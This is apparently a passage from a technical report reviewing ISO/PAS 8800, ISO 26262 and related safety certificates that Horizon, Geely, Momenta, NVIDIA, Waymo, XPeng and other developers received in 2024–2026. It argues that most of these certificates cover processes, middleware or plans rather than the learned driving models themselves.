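Horizon Robotics received an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate from exida at the Shanghai motor show on 25 April 2025, about four months after the document was published. According to the Chinese trade site Laoyaoba, the certificate covers Horizon's AI safety process, which the company has combined with its processes for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and cybersecurity. Five days later, MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety technology firm, announced that the German assessor DEKRA had certified its AI safety development process.

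In August 2025, SGS-TÜV Saar certified that the "safety process architecture" of the carmaker Geely Auto meets ISO/PAS 8800. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) calls this the world's first certification for AI safety process compliance, although Horizon already had one. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) says only that Geely was the first car manufacturer to receive one. A good process might require deletion experiments like the one by Guo and colleagues, but the certificate does not report how any of Geely's driving models would perform in one.

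TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first ISO/PAS 8800 certification in August 2026, for the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. TÜV Rheinland says that safety evidence for AI software must include results from datasets, models, testing and monitoring in operation. An audit of management processes can check how Dongfeng plans to produce those results, but it doesn't replace them. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification as a separate service.

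Certificates from different assessors may not be equivalent. TÜV Rheinland warns on its page about these services that interpreting the new standard is complex and that the requirements "are not always clearly defined". ISO plans a technical report on applying the standard, but DIN lists it as begun only in June 2026, so the assessors who issued the 2025 certificates had to interpret the standard without it.

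XPeng's certificate could be the most relevant to end-to-end driving, but its scope is unclear. Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Earns ISO 8800 Certification* (2026) reports that UL Solutions certified the Chinese carmaker in May 2026, without stating whether the certificate covers a process or a product. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), XPeng's second-generation driving model has an end-to-end architecture from vision to action, and the company planned to put it in cars from early 2026. A product certificate for that model would be an important precedent, while a process certificate would put XPeng in the same position as Horizon and Geely.

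The report on XPeng's certificate also claims that the EU has incorporated ISO/PAS 8800 into its approval process for Level 4 systems, and that a draft Chinese rule requires compliance with the standard's data safety requirements from Level 3. It cites no clause for either claim. It also describes the standard as requiring explainable AI, which is hard to reconcile with ISO's preference for arguments over detailed rules, so the regulatory claims need confirmation from the authorities.

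ResearchInChina's *Vehicle Functional Safety and Safety Of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF) Research Report* (2026) describes a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which China's industry ministry published in September 2025. The draft requires functional safety and SOTIF work to follow GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267, the Chinese counterparts of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. This would make previously recommended practices a condition for selling a car.

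### How close the certificates come to the driving model

Horizon has certificates for several layers beneath its driving software. According to Laoyaoba, Horizon's Journey 5 and Journey 6 computing platforms have ISO 26262 product certificates at ASIL B(D). An ASIL B(D) element meets only part of a decomposed ASIL D requirement, so a carmaker that needs ASIL D has to add a second, independent element.

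Horizon's driver-assistance system, Horizon SuperDrive (HSD), runs on a computer called the HSD 600. MarkLines' *Horizon Robotics' HSD 600 domain controller receives ISO 26262 ASIL D certification* reports that UL Solutions certified this computer to ASIL D. MarkLines' *Horizon Robotics HSD ADAS Application Development Platform Achieves ISO 26262 Functional Safety* reports that exida certified the platform developers use to build HSD applications, with ASIL D for the communication core.

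The certificate closest to a driving function is for automatic emergency braking, which Horizon Robotics' *Unified and Scalable All-Scenario Smart Driving Solutions* lists as a product certified to ASIL B. ISO 26262 covers only faults, so the certificate is not evidence of how often the system misses a pedestrian in low sun.

Horizon's process certificate also appears in publicity for its products. SMM's *Horizon Robotics unveils major upgrade to HSD driving assistance system* mentions the ISO/PAS 8800 certificate while describing how Horizon reinforces HSD's safety. A buyer could easily assume that exida certified HSD itself rather than Horizon's process.

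The table lists the main announcements, including two that used other criteria. "Undated" means that the announcement has no clear date.

| Date | Developer | Standard | What the assessor examined | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Momenta | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Communication middleware | TÜV Rheinland |
| January 2025 | Baidu Apollo | ISO 26262, ASIL D | VOS SYS software framework | SGS |
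| April 2025 | Horizon Robotics | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety process | exida |
| April 2025 | MUNIK | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety development process | DEKRA |
| August 2025 | Geely Auto | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety process | SGS-TÜV Saar |
| November 2025 | Waymo | None of the four | Safety case programme | TÜV SÜD |
| March 2026 | Momenta | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Three middleware modules | TÜV Rheinland |
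| March 2026 | Mobileye | None of the four | Safety management system | TÜV SÜD |
| May 2026 | XPeng | ISO/PAS 8800 | Not stated | UL Solutions |
| August 2026 | Dongfeng | ISO/PAS 8800 | Management processes | TÜV Rheinland |
| Undated | Horizon Robotics | ISO 26262, ASIL D | HSD 600 computer | UL Solutions |
| Undated | Horizon Robotics | ISO 26262, up to ASIL D | HSD application development platform | exida |
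| Undated | NVIDIA | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety planning and test strategy for a Level 4 system | TÜV Rheinland |

### Momenta's middleware

Momenta's certificates have the clearest boundary. TÜV Rheinland certified parts of the company's middleware, which Momenta describes as the layer between the driving algorithms and the operating system or hardware. Momenta compares the algorithms to an aeroplane's pilot and the middleware to its flight-control system. The certified communication module carries messages between all the driving software. The three modules certified in 2026 start and stop programs, control the state of the whole system, and monitor and report faults.

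The assessment therefore did not cover the driving model. In 2024, Momenta described a model that combines perception and planning in one network, and called the communication module a key component of the driving system. Its later end-to-end model, R6, went into production cars in the third quarter of 2025. Both models appear in the certificate announcements only as context.

If the network stops producing trajectories while the car approaches the pedestrian 25 m ahead, the fault-monitoring module could detect and report this. But if the network delivers, on time, a trajectory that runs through the pedestrian, all four modules have worked correctly and there may be no fault to report.

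Momenta also reports that the certification process tested every line of code and every function. Such testing is meaningful for middleware, but it would reveal little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

### NVIDIA's Level 4 system

NVIDIA's Level 4 system had the broadest assessment in the table. Topan, Anand and colleagues report in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that TÜV Rheinland assessed the planning for functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety, and the strategy for verification and validation. They also name UL 4600 as a framework for NVIDIA's safety case, but this assessment did not cover it.

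Because the assessment included planning for AI safety, the learned driving software was probably within its scope. However, a plan describes evidence that engineers intend to produce, and an assessor can agree to the amount of testing it proposes before a test car has driven any of it. For example, one illustrative requirement in the framework allows one camera perception error relevant to lane changes in 10,000 hours. By the rule in ISO 21448's annex, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without an error.

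A team with a monolithic model would have no perception output to check against that requirement. It could instead use another example requirement, which limits dangerous conflicts at intersections to one in 20,000 hours.

Assessing the results would be much harder than assessing the plan. Topan and colleagues refer to targets of one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. Demonstrating even the less strict target by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a fatal failure, or 82 years for the earlier fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day. NVIDIA therefore relies heavily on simulation. To measure the simulator's realism, NVIDIA's engineers use it to replay a recorded drive with the same software and inputs, then compare the result with what happened on the road. An assessor would have to judge whether the differences are small enough, and whether the test data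 matches how customers will drive.

TÜV Rheinland has also assessed NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving software more directly, but NVIDIA reports that this assessment covered United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA presents its assessed hardware, software and processes as a safety foundation for customers moving to end-to-end architectures. These components and processes can support the claim that a computer runs the tested network correctly, which is only one of the claims in a safety case for the car.

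NVIDIA also has an inspection laboratory that checks partners' software and systems on NVIDIA's platform. NVIDIA says the laboratory's accreditation covers ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and describes the laboratory's reports and certificates as input to later certification. Accreditation provides some assurance of competence and impartiality, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its platform, so a certificate from a separate assessor is stronger evidence.

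### Waymo's safety case programme

Waymo's safety case covers the behaviour of the complete driverless car, so it also covers the learned driving software. Waymo states that TÜV SÜD reviewed its processes for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they apply these processes consistently.

TÜV SÜD did more than review documents, but it still audited a method. If the safety case contains a claim about braking for pedestrians, the audit supports the conclusion that Waymo has a sound procedure for choosing the evidence for that claim. Waymo does not report that TÜV SÜD recalculated a miss rate or tested a car, so the audit doesn't establish whether the evidence is sufficient.

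The British autonomy company Oxa makes a stronger claim in *Safety is our business*, that it is the only autonomy company whose safety case has been recognised by a global certification institute, BSI. Assessing a safety case could include examining the evidence for each claim in it, but Oxa's statement does not identify a standard or explain what the recognition involved.

The search found no certificate for Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving systems. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) presents a framework that the university and Wayve developed together for testing datasets. The framework could help produce evidence for a safety case, but it is not an assessment of Wayve's model. In a job advertisement for a safety engineer, Wayve asks for at least five years of experience with ISO 26262, including Part 6. This suggests that Wayve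 uses the standard, but not that its driving model conforms to it.
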